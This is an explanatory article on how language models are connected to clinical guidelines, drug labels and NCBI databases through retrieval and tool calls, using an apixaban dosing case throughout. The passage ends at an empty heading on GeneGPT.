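# Retrieval-augmented and tool-augmented language models for clinical decisions

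## Why language models are connected to medical sources

Large language models, the software behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, can answer questions about diagnosis and treatment from what they learned in training. Many clinicians now use them this way. Developers can also connect a model to outside sources, such as treatment guidelines, research papers, drug labels, gene databases, dose calculators and the patient's record, so that it consults them before answering. This is meant to make the answers more accurate and safer, and to let clinicians check them.

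A doctor wants to prescribe apixaban (brand name Eliquis) to a 74-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart and so can cause a stroke. Apixaban is an anticoagulant, a drug that makes blood clot less readily. The man weighs 70 kg, and his kidneys work poorly, so his blood level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove, is high at 2.9 mg/dL. The doctor needs to find the right dose, because too little leaves him exposed to a stroke and too much can make him bleed.

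### What a model retains from training

A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is, and writes by picking likely continuations one small piece at a time. Developers train it on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit. The parameters stay fixed after training, which is why He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Biomedicine*, count static knowledge among the main obstacles to medical use. The model has no documents to consult, so whatever it writes about a drug such as apixaban comes from its parameters.

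A language model's knowledge cut-off is the date when its training text ends. In practice, this date is imprecise. *Dated Data* (2024) compared the cut-offs that developers report with how recent the models' knowledge of particular sources was, and found large differences. These arise because web crawls contain a lot of material older than the crawl date, and because the removal of duplicate documents often goes wrong. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists a developer-reported cut-off of January 2025, a model-reported cut-off of April 2024, and two measured break points, in February 2023 and December 2024.

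Models' medical knowledge also weakens gradually as the material gets newer. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions from pairs of older and newer versions of the same guideline. Each question offered the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". Accuracy declined steadily as the guidelines got newer, with no sudden drop at the cut-off date. They suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text because it has had less time to accumulate citations. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model in 2025, chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time. *Facts Fade Fast* (2025) tested eight models on questions based on systematic reviews, which are studies that gather all the research on a question. The answers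 to 512 of its questions had changed over the years, and all eight models had memorized outdated answers. Later models have later cut-offs, but they are still likely to know the newest guidance least well.

A hallucination is a different kind of error, a plausible falsehood that the model presents with confidence. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They explain that a model can learn spelling from patterns in its training text but can't work out a stranger's birthday that way. They prove that a model's rate of false statements is at least roughly twice its error rate on the simpler task of sorting valid statements from invalid ones. For facts without a pattern, they expect the hallucination rate after initial training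 to be at least the share of such facts that occur exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays occur exactly once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

Further training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" instead of guessing, but most tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else. A guess can therefore only raise the score, so developers who optimize for these tests end up rewarding guesses.

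A general understanding of medicine isn't enough to work out that a dosing threshold is 1.5 mg/dL rather than 1.7. A language model will reproduce the rule if it appeared often in its training data, but may give a plausible but incorrect number if it appeared only once. An outdated answer can be harder to catch than an invented one, because a clinician who trained under the old guideline may agree with it.

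### Retrieval, tool calls and agents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and giving them to the model before it answers. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the software might search a collection of US drug labels, find the dosing paragraph for apixaban and add it to the prompt with the question. That paragraph sets the dose at 5 mg twice daily, reduced to 2.5 mg twice daily for patients with at least two of three characteristics: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. He has only the high creatinine, so the answer is 5 mg twice daily. This depends on the search finding the right paragraph, which it often fails to do. RAG appeals over retraining partly because it needs less computation. *Retrieval-augmented generation for generative artificial intelligence in health care*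 (Yang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes it as generally less computationally demanding than training a model further for a specific task, and more flexible to update.

A tool call is a structured request that the model writes and other software executes, returning the result to the model. The European dosing rule for apixaban depends on creatinine clearance, an estimate of how much blood the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute. Instead of doing the arithmetic itself, the model can send the patient's sex, age, weight and creatinine to a calculator that applies the Cockcroft–Gault equation. For a man, this is

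(140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine) = (140 − 74) × 70 ÷ (72 × 2.9) ≈ 22 mL/min.

The same mechanism lets a model query the literature and gene databases of the US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI).

An agent is a model that makes several tool calls in sequence, using each result to decide the next step. An agent given only the man's record number and the question "what dose of apixaban?" could open the record, read his age, weight and creatinine, run the calculator and look up the label in force in his country. If his medication list included itraconazole, an antifungal drug, the agent would have a reason to look up interactions, and it would find an instruction in the US label to halve the 5 mg dose. A single search for "apixaban dose kidney disease" might miss that instruction.

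The record also matters because the dose depends on why the patient takes the drug. Sorce, Ciuppa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* that the dose reductions for atrial fibrillation do not apply to the treatment of clots in the veins or lungs. An elderly, underweight patient with kidney disease gets a reduced dose to prevent a stroke but a full dose to treat a clot in the lung, which they call "counter-intuitive, but correct". A model that retrieves a passage about the wrong condition can therefore give the wrong dose while citing a real source.

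### Why the right answer depends on place and date

Clinicians take much of their guidance from clinical practice guidelines, which are recommendations for diagnosing or treating a condition. Specialist societies such as the European Association of Urology issue them, as do public agencies such as Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. The most common definition comes from *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), by the US Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine). It requires a systematic review of the evidence and an assessment of the benefits and harms of the alternatives. According to the McMaster Health Forum's *Guidelines*, a panel of experts screened for conflicts of interest then agrees on the recommendations by consensus. Guidelines are meant to inform decisions about individual patients, and doctors remain free to depart from them.

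Panels usually grade both the strength of a recommendation and the quality of the evidence behind it. Under GRADE, a widely used system, a recommendation is either strong or conditional, and certainty in the evidence ranges from high to very low. European cardiologists use classes I to III and levels A to C for much the same purpose. A model can easily drop these grades when it summarizes a recommendation, which can turn "consider this drug for some patients" into "give this drug".

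A drug label is a separate kind of document, which a regulator approves for its own market. The man with a clearance of 22 mL/min gets three different answers from three of them:

- **United States:** 5 mg twice daily. The FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information*, from the Food and Drug Administration, contains only the two-out-of-three rule for reducing the dose on grounds of age, weight or kidney function.
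- **European Union:** 2.5 mg twice daily. The EMA's *Summary of Product Characteristics*, from the European Medicines Agency, has the same rule, but adds the lower dose for any atrial fibrillation patient with a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min.
- **Australia:** no apixaban at all. The official product information, *Australian PI*, rules the drug out below 25 mL/min, citing limited experience with such patients.

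Regulators reached different rules, none of them a mistake, because the main trial of apixaban in atrial fibrillation excluded patients with a clearance below 25 mL/min and so couldn't guide dosing for them. The Hospitalist's *Associations of apixaban dose with safety and effectiveness outcomes* summarizes a study by Xu and colleagues of patients with severe kidney disease who were not on hemodialysis. Those taking 5 mg had 1.6 times the bleeding risk of those taking 2.5 mg (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 2.54), with no difference in stroke or death. Doctors had chosen the doses, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result supports the European rule. Guidelines differ between countries for similar reasons, and also because health systems differ in their available drugs and budgets.

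Guidelines also change. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) collected 1,709 changes to recommendations from 275 guideline series and sorted them into 12 types. The largest group was new recommendations, with 541. Another 152 changed a dose or schedule, 149 changed the strength or certainty of existing advice, and others widened or narrowed the group of eligible patients. Some changes reverse earlier advice. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, a drug for urothelial cancer, the most common form of bladder cancer. The European Association of Urology removed its recommendations for the drug in 2025, after US approval for that use was withdrawn. A model trained on older text could still recommend it.

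### The three reasons for retrieval

The case for connecting models to sources rests on current information, local or patient-specific information, and sources that a clinician can check.

The most obvious reason is to keep the information current. A hospital can replace a document in a searchable collection on the day a guideline changes, but it cannot update a model's parameters that quickly. However, a model may not apply the new text it is given. Zeng and colleagues gave 14 models both the old recommendation and the evidence from the updated guideline. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognized the change in 98.0% of cases and was clinically correct in 91.6%, but it carried over the whole revision in only 77.9%. Another model, GPT-5, graded the answers, but two clinicians who assessed a sample of 300 also found a wide gap between recognizing a revision and fully applying it.

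Local and patient-specific facts are a stronger argument for retrieval, since training cannot supply some of them. A model has no access to this man's creatinine or allergies unless someone enters them or it retrieves the record. Local guidance may be public but make up a tiny part of the training text. Yang and colleagues note that English sources made up about 93% of the text behind GPT-3, a 2020 model. Values in the record can also be misapplied, because laboratories often report kidney function as an estimated filtration rate from a newer equation, while the dose thresholds for apixaban and other anticoagulants in its class are based on the older Cockcroft–Gault equation. Sorce and colleagues report that this mismatch changes the dose in 4% to 34% of patients, depending on the drug.

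Clinicians need sources because they are accountable for what they prescribe. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) observe that health professionals routinely consult authoritative sources when a decision is uncertain or the stakes are high, and that language models can invent references. A link to the dosing section of the right drug label lets a doctor check the dose in a minute. A person still has to do the checking, and Yang and colleagues warn that without human inspection it is hard to tell which parts of an answer came from which retrieved text.

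Reviews of the field, such as *Retrieval augmented generation for large language models in healthcare* (Amugongo, Mascheroni and colleagues, 2025), also present retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. This prediction holds only if the search finds the right passage and the model uses it properly, so it needs testing.

### Accuracy, safety and checkability

An accurate answer agrees with the best available evidence or the applicable guideline, and a safe answer does not lead to harm. An answer can be one without the other. Suppose an Australian doctor asks about the man above and the model replies that he should not take apixaban. This reply is accurate under the Australian label, but if he already takes the drug and the reply leaves out the need for another anticoagulant, he may stop and have a stroke, a danger that carries a boxed warning on the US label. This is an error of omission, a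 failure to recommend something the patient needs, and a test that only marks statements true or false will miss it. Wrong answers also differ in severity, since a doubled dose may matter much more than a wrong approval date.

Whether an answer is correct is separate from whether its sources support it. A model can answer correctly while citing an irrelevant paper, or cite a real guideline but misread it and answer wrongly. In experiments by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 70.5% on a set of exam-style questions with a standard RAG system and 71.1% without retrieval. These scores don't measure whether the cited passages were useful. On an overlapping set of questions, only 41% of the retrieved passages that the model cited contained information essential to the answer.

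Researchers have studied these questions with very different designs, and each design can answer only some of them.

| Kind of study | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Same base model with and without retrieval | Whether retrieval itself improved or worsened the answers |
| Questions drawn from guidelines | Whether answers match the recommendations in a particular guideline |
| Stress tests with irrelevant, conflicting, outdated or falsified sources | How a system behaves when the search goes wrong, though not how often that happens in practice |
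| Citation audits | Whether the cited sources exist and support the claims |
| Blinded comparisons of products | Which product's answers experts rate higher, but not why, since products differ in base model as well as in search |
| Observation of use | What clinicians ask and how often, with little on whether the answers were right |
| Randomized studies with physicians | Whether access to the system changes physicians' decisions, and whether patients do better if the study follows them |

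## How guidelines and papers are found and passed to the model

Most medical RAG systems follow the same steps. Developers choose a corpus (the documents the system can search), split it into short passages, and index them in advance. When a question arrives, a retriever ranks the passages by estimated relevance, a slower model often reorders the best candidates, and the top few go into a prompt with the question. The language model then writes an answer and cites passages. Any of these steps can lose a sentence that the answer depends on, and later steps can rarely recover it.

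### Choosing the corpus

Research on medical RAG relies mostly on public text. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Medicine* (Yang, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 251 studies, of which 90 used collections of research papers, 68 used guidelines, 34 used patient records and 31 used textbooks. Among the 229 studies that reported their data sources, 80% used only public data. Researchers have done much less testing with hospital protocols and local drug lists, which models are least likely to have learned in training.

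Licences also limit a corpus. PubMed, the US index of biomedical papers, offers abstracts, but publishers charge for the full text of many papers, and abstracts often leave out doses and exclusions. A guideline that anyone can read online may still have terms that forbid copying it into a database. In *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence* (2025), Lewis, Thio and colleagues built a search system for guidelines from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), using text from NICE's official interface. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues used 436 topic summaries from BMJ Best Practice, a subscription reference for clinicians. A developer without such access has a gap in the corpus, and nothing warns the user of it, because a typical retriever returns its nearest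 matches even when the right document is missing.

Developers also choose what to keep from each source. Lewis and colleagues kept 300 of the 2,164 documents supplied by NICE's interface. They left out the technology appraisals, in which NICE judges whether a new drug is worth its cost, so a question about a new cancer drug may have no answer in the corpus. In *ARCagent* (2026), a system for questions about chronic fatigue syndrome (ME/CFS), one US report from 2015 supplies 929 of the 1,706 passages. A long report like this has many more chances to reach the top of a ranking than a short guideline, even if the guideline is newer.

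### Splitting documents into passages

The NICE guidelines average 9,611 words. Lewis and colleagues split them at their main headings, divided any piece longer than 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) into parts that overlapped by 50 tokens, and merged pieces shorter than 200 tokens. This gave 10,195 passages. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) explains that the best length is a compromise, because longer passages carry more context but also more irrelevant text, while shorter ones are easier to find but may lack context.

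A bad cut can remove a contraindication. One NICE recommendation concerns a clot in the large veins of the pelvis and thigh, called an iliofemoral deep vein thrombosis, and a treatment that delivers a clot-dissolving drug through a catheter. Suppose the software counts characters and happens to cut the recommendation in the middle:

- **Passage A ends:** Consider catheter-directed thrombolysis for people with symptomatic iliofemoral deep vein thrombosis who have
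- **Passage B begins:** symptoms for under 14 days, good functional status, at least a year's life expectancy and a low risk of bleeding.

A doctor asks about thrombolysis for a patient with a blood clot who had a bleeding stomach ulcer last month. Passage A, which contains the treatment recommendation, shares most of the question's terms. Passage B, which contains the bleeding condition, mentions neither the clot nor the treatment, so it ranks much lower and may never reach the model. If the model receives only the recommendation, it can endorse a clot-dissolving drug for a patient who may bleed to death from it, and cite a real NICE guideline in support.

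An overlap of 50 tokens would repair passage B, which would begin with the end of passage A. But the truncated passage A would remain in the index and could still rank first. Another method, called small-to-big, searches short passages and then gives the model the longer text around each match. Neither method helps when the exception is in a different chapter or in the drug's label.

Tables and flowcharts are harder still. A dose in a table can't be interpreted without its column heading, and crude splitting can put the two in different passages. In *From PDF to Evidence*, Lin and Du (2026) made a passage from each table row with its headings attached, and from each arrow in a flowchart. They tested this on 199 questions about 26 guidelines in English and Chinese. When the answer was in a table, the right table was among the top five results 75% of the time, against 51% when they indexed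 each page element without its context. Their method did worse when the answer was in ordinary text (44% against 54%), because its passages bundled several paragraphs together. It succeeded on only 2 of the 15 flowchart questions, because they had converted the flowcharts of just one guideline. Splitting at headings found the right page about as often as their full method (87.4% against 87.9%), so the extra work helps mainly with tables.

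Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*, compared two ways of splitting four European heart guidelines into passages. The coarser version kept recommendation tables whole and had 525 passages, while the finer one gave each recommendation its own passage, with its grade attached, and had 1,035. They had GPT-5.4 answer 160 questions from memory, broke the answers into single claims and checked each claim against retrieved passages. Over three runs, both versions caught 42 of the 59 clinician-confirmed errors. Restricting the finer search to the right guideline and section raised this to 47, but the filter used the section each question was written from, which a real system would have to identify.

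### Searching by keyword

BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a passage D for a question Q by adding up a contribution from each term q in the question:

score(D, Q) = Σ IDF(q) × f(q, D) × (k₁ + 1) ÷ [f(q, D) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |D| ÷ avgdl)]

Here f(q, D) is the number of times the term occurs in the passage, |D| is the length of the passage and avgdl is the average length. Developers choose the constants, usually between 1.2 and 2 for k₁ and between 0.5 and 0.8 for b. IDF, or inverse document frequency, measures how rare a term is. If n(q) of the N passages contain it, then

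IDF(q) = ln[(N − n(q) + 0.5) ÷ (n(q) + 0.5) + 1]

Among 10,195 passages, a drug name that occurs in 5 has an IDF of 7.5 and a word that occurs in 5,000 has an IDF of 0.7, so the drug name counts about ten times as much. Each repetition of a word within a passage adds less than the one before. With k₁ at 1.5 and a passage of average length, one occurrence multiplies the IDF by 1, two by 1.43 and ten by 2.17, and the factor never reaches 2.5. The term containing b lowers the scores of long passages, because they contain more words of every kind.

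BM25 works well for exact terms such as drug names and gene symbols. It fails when the question and the guideline use different words, so a search for "blood thinner" misses a passage that only uses the word "anticoagulants".

### Searching by meaning

Dense retrieval gets around this problem by comparing meanings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, a list of perhaps a thousand or more numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have vectors that point in similar directions. The retriever then computes the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

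cos(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

The numerator of the cosine formula is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors number by number and adds up the results. The denominator is the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means that the vectors point the same way. Lewis and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 in advance, so they need only the dot product. In the review by Yang, Wong and colleagues, 84% of the studies that reported a method used dense retrieval alone, 5% used keywords alone and 11% combined them. Most of the embedding models were trained mainly on English text, which makes them less reliable for guidelines and records in other languages.

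A high cosine similarity shows that two texts are about the same subject, but the passage may still rule out what the doctor proposes. Lewis and colleagues give an example of a good match, with a similarity of 0.95, between the NICE recommendation above and a question about thrombolysis for a patient who has had symptoms for a month. The recommendation's 14-day limit excludes this patient.

An embedding model needs many examples of questions paired with relevant documents to learn which texts belong together, and such examples are scarce in medicine. For *MedCPT*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) at NCBI took them from three years of PubMed search logs. They removed searches for authors and journals, then paired the remaining 87 million queries with the articles that users had clicked on, which gave 255 million pairs.

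MedCPT has one encoder for queries and another for the titles and abstracts of articles. During training, the software takes a batch of pairs and treats every other article in the batch as a wrong answer. For query i, the loss to be reduced is

Lᵢ = −ln[exp(qᵢ · dᵢ) ÷ Σₘ exp(qᵢ · dₘ)]

where dᵢ is the clicked article and the sum runs over all articles in the batch. If the clicked article scores 5 and two others score 3 and 1, the fraction is 0.87 and the loss is 0.14. Reducing the loss moves each query's vector closer to its clicked article and away from the rest. A second loss does the same from articles to queries, and pairs with more clicks carry more weight.

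The other articles in a batch are close to random, so the retriever learns only coarse distinctions at this stage. Jin and colleagues therefore trained a second model, a reranker, on 18.3 million harder pairs. They used queries that exact word matching could not answer and took the wrong answers from the retriever's top results. On five biomedical search tests, the retriever alone averaged slightly less than BM25 (0.443 against 0.454), while the retriever and reranker together averaged 0.510. BM25 with a small general-purpose reranker reached 0.497, so much of the gain came from reranking.

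MedCPT can also confuse similar names. For example, a search for the gene MAP3K3 also returns articles that mention only MAP3K7. Clicks are weak evidence of relevance, since someone may click on a promising title and find that the article doesn't answer their question.

### Combining and reranking the results

Keyword and dense search fail on different questions, so some systems run both. Their scores are not comparable, because a cosine can't exceed 1 and a BM25 score can. Reciprocal rank fusion, which Cormack, Clarke and Büttcher (2009) introduced in *Reciprocal Rank Fusion outperforms Condorcet and individual Rank Learning Methods*, ignores the scores and uses only a passage's position in each list:

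RRF(d) = Σ 1 ÷ (60 + rank of d)

If the thrombolysis recommendation comes second in the keyword list and fifth in the dense list, its score is 1/62 + 1/65 = 0.0315. It ranks higher than a passage that comes first in one list and is missing from the other, which scores 1/61 = 0.0164. Without the constant 60, the recommendation would score 1/2 + 1/5 = 0.7 and rank below the other passage, which would score 1. Cormack and colleagues chose 60 in a pilot experiment, in which any value from 30 to 100 worked about equally well.

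The formula favours passages that both searches rank highly, so it can push down an exact match that only the keyword search found. It can also make a good ranking worse by combining it with a weaker one. In the NICE system, dense retrieval alone ranked the right passage first for 71.8% of test questions, BM25 alone for 48.2%, and a weighted fusion of the two for 69.9%. However, the fusion placed the right passage in the top ten slightly more often than dense retrieval did (98.9% against 98.5%).

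A reranker then processes the question together with each of the best candidate passages, so it can relate "the past month" in the question to "14 days" in the recommendation. The embedding model, by contrast, has to encode each passage before the question is known. The reranker would be too slow to run on all 10,195 passages for every question. In the NICE system, reranking raised the share of questions with the right passage ranked first from 69.9% to 81.0%.

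These figures make the search look easier than it is. A language model wrote each test question from the passage the system then had to find, so every question had an answer in the corpus, often in similar words. Kim and colleagues had medical experts judge the passages that a MedCPT search returned for 200 patient and exam questions. For 31% of the questions, none of the top 16 was relevant.

### Writing the prompt and the citations

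Lewis and colleagues give the model the ten best passages and instruct it to use only those. It must copy relevant tables intact and not invent links. If the passages don't contain the answer, it must reply that it found no relevant NICE guidelines. That reply is safer than a guess, but it depends on the model detecting that the passages are inadequate.

Giving a model too few passages can make its answer incomplete. *MAM-AI* (2026) describes an on-device system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar that gives its small model only three passages to limit delay. These may contain only part of a multi-step protocol, and a model that sticks to its sources will then present that part as if it were complete.

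Citations are more reliable when software records where each passage came from. *DIASENTINEL* (2026), a diabetes screening system, stores the source, section and page with each of 382 passages from the American Diabetes Association's 2026 standards, and links every recommendation in its reports to them. Advice without a supporting passage appears as general guidance with no citation. This should prevent invented references, though not misreadings of real ones.

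The model can also extract guideline text instead of rewriting it, as in *SafeLLM* (2026). Extraction makes invented content less likely, but the model can still miss text it should include. In one test on guidelines from the NHS in Somerset, the method with the highest recall recovered only about 65% of the expected words.

### Several editions, several countries

A search can return a passage on the right topic from the wrong guideline. Old editions often remain online after they are replaced, and they may share most of their wording with the new ones, so neither BM25 nor cosine similarity can reliably distinguish them. In the audit by Masimov and colleagues, 37 of the 606 claims that the checking model had flagged as wrong followed a different edition of the guideline. Each passage therefore needs a label with its issuing body, country, date and status, and someone has to keep these labels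 up to date so that the software can exclude superseded text before ranking.

Bergamaschi and colleagues measured how much the edition matters. They wrote 630 cases about guidance that changed between December 2025 and September 2026, and tested seven of Google's Gemini models on them. Without sources, the models followed the new guidance in 70.9% of cases on average. Providing the updated topic summary raised this by 15.0 percentage points, but with the superseded summary every model scored lower than it did without sources. Another 731 cases each had a US and an international version. Without sources, the models scored 11.1 points higher on the US versions. Web search raised the international scores by 4.2 points, while providing the correct regional edition raised them by 18.9, so most of the possible benefit depended on finding the right edition.

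Two current guidelines can also disagree. *ARCagent* keeps a register of four such conflicts. The most serious is between NICE and IQWiG, a German health institute, over cognitive behavioural therapy for ME/CFS. The software subtracts 2.0 points from the ranking score of passages about these conflicts for ordinary questions, and adds 1.0 when the user asks about disagreements. This makes answers simpler, but a doctor who has never heard of a dispute is unlikely to ask about it.

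### Improving the query and the results

A long case description makes a poor query, because most of its words describe the patient and few appear in the guideline. Kim and colleagues have the model draft a rationale, then use the draft as the query. For the man with atrial fibrillation, the draft might mention apixaban, creatinine clearance and dose reduction, terms found on a drug label. The search can then succeed even if the dose in the draft is wrong. But if the draft starts from a wrong diagnosis, the search will collect evidence about the wrong disease. *RAR²* (2025) trains a model to write more useful drafts by sampling several, comparing the answers each leads to after retrieval, and adjusting the model towards the drafts that led to better answers.

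Clinicians learn to structure questions by population, intervention, comparison, outcome and time, or PICOT, and a model can do this for them. Prabha, Gomez-Cabello and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Decision Support with Adaptive Iterative Self-Query Retrieval*, give the example of someone who had nose surgery two days ago and asks how to manage swelling and pain. The model fills in the fields:

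| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Population | Patient two days after open rhinoplasty |
| Intervention | Control of swelling and pain |
| Comparison | None |
| Outcome | Less swelling, adequate pain relief |
| Time | 48 hours after surgery |

The system searches with these fields instead of the original question, which keeps it from retrieving advice for the second month after surgery. It ranks passages by a weighted sum of 50% cosine similarity, 30% shared keywords and 20% length. The length term rises up to 1,000 characters, the maximum passage length, so it favours longer passages, although Prabha and colleagues meant it to stop them from dominating.

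Their system also searches repeatedly, for up to ten rounds. After each answer, the model critiques its answer, adds missing terms to the query and searches again. The system keeps the answer with the highest confidence score, which reflects how closely the answer matches the query and the retrieved passages. An answer that follows the wrong guideline could therefore score well. The survey *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (2026) describes similar methods, including Self-BioRAG, in which the model reviews its response to refine the search.

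Kim and colleagues add a filter, trained on the experts' relevance judgements, that removes irrelevant passages before the model answers. Unlike a reranker, which only changes the order of the passages, a filter can leave the model with none. That may be better than giving it sixteen irrelevant ones, but a strict filter might also discard a passage that contains only an exception.

Some systems search a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things, such as "itraconazole interacts with apixaban". The retriever identifies the drugs and diseases in the question, follows their links and gives the model the connected part of the graph. This can bring together a set of facts that no single document contains. But a link can omit the conditions attached to a fact, as the badly split NICE recommendation did, for example by recording that apixaban treats atrial fibrillation without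 the kidney-function thresholds.

Some developers have the model or a small classifier first predict whether a question needs retrieval, because irrelevant passages can make a good answer worse and a strong model can answer many common factual questions without searching. However, a model that has memorized an outdated dose may skip the search that would have corrected it, so searching every time is safer for questions about doses, recent guidance and local rules.

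### Putting the whole guideline in the prompt

Many current models can take in an entire guideline at once, so it doesn't have to be split. The average NICE guideline is about 13,000 tokens long, and GPT-4.1, one of the models that Lewis and colleagues used, accepts a million. But all 300 guidelines together contain 2.9 million words, or nearly 4 million tokens, so the system still has to select which ones to give the model.

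Bergamaschi and colleagues let the models choose up to five topic summaries from a list of 354 titles, then gave them the full text of their choices. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose the right summary for 97.3% of treatment questions, where the disease was usually known or suspected. It chose the right one for only 56.1% of questions about which disease the patient might have, because the same symptoms can fit many titles.

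Even when given the right document, all seven models did worse with the full summary than with a condensed extract. Bergamaschi and colleagues attribute this to the summary covering many kinds of patient, which means a model can apply advice meant for someone else. With the right extract, Gemini 3.8 Flash followed the guidance in 96.2% of cases, compared with 83.1% without sources. But the comparison favours the extracts, because the researchers generated the test cases from the same structured text. Passages from an ordinary search would rarely fit a question so well.

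Whole documents also give the model more text to process. In *SafeLLM*, selecting the relevant sections of NICE guidelines cut the input from about 5,000 words to 835. Lin and Du found that five whole pages contained 3.8 times as much text as five of their smaller passages, but included the right page about equally often.

A sensible compromise is to search for the right guideline and then give the model complete sections of it. For the patient with the recent ulcer, the full section on thrombolysis would include the condition about bleeding. The system would still have to check the drug's label separately for warnings that appear only there.

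## How models query the NCBI databases

A guideline search returns the highest-ranking passages, which may not include the right one. A database lookup can be more exact. Every paper in PubMed and every gene in NCBI's Gene database has its own number, and software that sends that number gets back only that record. NCBI runs 38 such databases, and language models can query them through tool calls. Most research on these calls uses questions about genes and DNA, because the answers are short and easy to check.

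### Searching and fetching with the E-utilities

The E-utilities are nine programs on NCBI's servers. Software runs one by requesting a web address with a fixed syntax, which *Entrez Programming Utilities Help* (NCBI, 2010) describes. The address starts with `eutils.ncbi.nlm.nih.gov/entrez/eutils/`, followed by the program's name and then its arguments, such as the database to search.

A lookup usually takes two requests. The first goes to esearch, which takes search words and returns a list of identifiers. The second sends those identifiers to esummary, which returns a short summary of each record, or to efetch, which returns the full records.

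For the man with atrial fibrillation and poor kidney function, a model could look for recent papers on apixaban by adding this to the fixed address:

`esearch.fcgi?db=pubmed&term=apixaban[title]+AND+kidney[title]&datetype=pdat&mindate=2020&maxdate=2026&sort=relevance&retmax=5&retmode=json`

| Argument | What it controls |
|---|---|
| db | The database to search |
| term | The search words. Square brackets limit a word to one field, a plus sign stands for a space, and AND, OR and NOT must be in capitals |
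| datetype, mindate, maxdate | The range of dates, here dates of publication |
| sort | The order of the results. The default varies between databases and can differ from the order on NCBI's website |
| retmax | The largest number of identifiers to return (20 if omitted) |
| retmode | The format of the reply (XML if omitted) |

The reply contains up to five PubMed numbers but no titles or abstracts. To get the abstracts, the model puts the numbers into a second request. With two numbers that NCBI uses as an example, this would be:

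`efetch.fcgi?db=pubmed&id=17284678,9997&rettype=abstract&retmode=text`

The first request would miss a paper with "renal" in its title instead of "kidney". If a narrow search like this returns nothing, a model may wrongly conclude that nobody has studied the question. A misspelt drug name can have the same effect, because NCBI offers PubMed's spelling correction only on the website and through a separate program, espell. Another program, ecitmatch, finds the PubMed ID for a given citation, so software can use it to check whether a reference exists.

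Gene queries follow the same pattern. Many genes have several names, and older papers often use one that is no longer official. To find the official symbol for LMP10, a model can send:

`esearch.fcgi?db=gene&term=LMP10&sort=relevance&retmax=5&retmode=json`

This returns three identifiers, which go into the second request:

`efetch.fcgi?db=gene&id=19171,5699,8138&retmax=5&retmode=json`

Record 5699 is the human gene PSMB10, also called LMP10, so PSMB10 is the answer. Record 19171 is the mouse version of the gene, and record 8138 is an old entry that NCBI has merged into 5699. Adding `+AND+human[organism]` to the search term would have excluded the mouse gene.

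Some mistakes in a request produce no error message. NCBI notes that its servers generally ignore inappropriate arguments. If a model invents an argument called `maxresults` and sets it to 100, it will probably get the default 20 results with no sign that there were more.

NCBI sends an error message to software that makes more than three requests a second, or ten with a free API key. An agent that looks up twenty genes at once will exceed this limit, so developers need to make the software wait and try again. Otherwise, the model may receive the error message instead of a record.

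The interface also changes over time. NLM Technical Bulletin's *Updates to PMC's ESearch and EPost E-utilities APIs Coming in Early February* (2026) announced that API searches of PubMed Central, the archive of free full-text papers, would start to return the same results as its redesigned website. Old requests would mostly still work but could return different papers.

### Comparing DNA sequences with BLAST

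BLAST searches for DNA or protein sequences similar to a given one. A laboratory can use it to find out which species or which part of the human genome a piece of DNA comes from. A search can take too long for an immediate reply, so the software submits it and collects the result later. NCBI's *Common URL API* uses a single program for both steps, with a CMD argument to tell them apart:

1. `Blast.cgi?CMD=Put&PROGRAM=blastn&DATABASE=core_nt&QUERY=` followed by the sequence. The reply contains a request ID, or RID.
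2. `Blast.cgi?CMD=Get&FORMAT_TYPE=Text&RID=` followed by that ID. The reply is either a notice that the search is still running or the list of matches.

NCBI asks software to contact its BLAST server at most once every 10 seconds, and to check on any one search at most once a minute. It moves users with more than 100 searches a day to a slower queue. A model may misread a "still running" notice as a failed search, so most systems use ordinary code to wait for the results.

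Developers can avoid the queue by running BLAST on their own computers. *GeneGenie* (Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues, 2026) reports that BLAST searches a local copy of the human genome in one to three seconds, about 100 times faster than NCBI's server. The copy takes up 30 GB, and someone has to keep it current.

### GeneGPT

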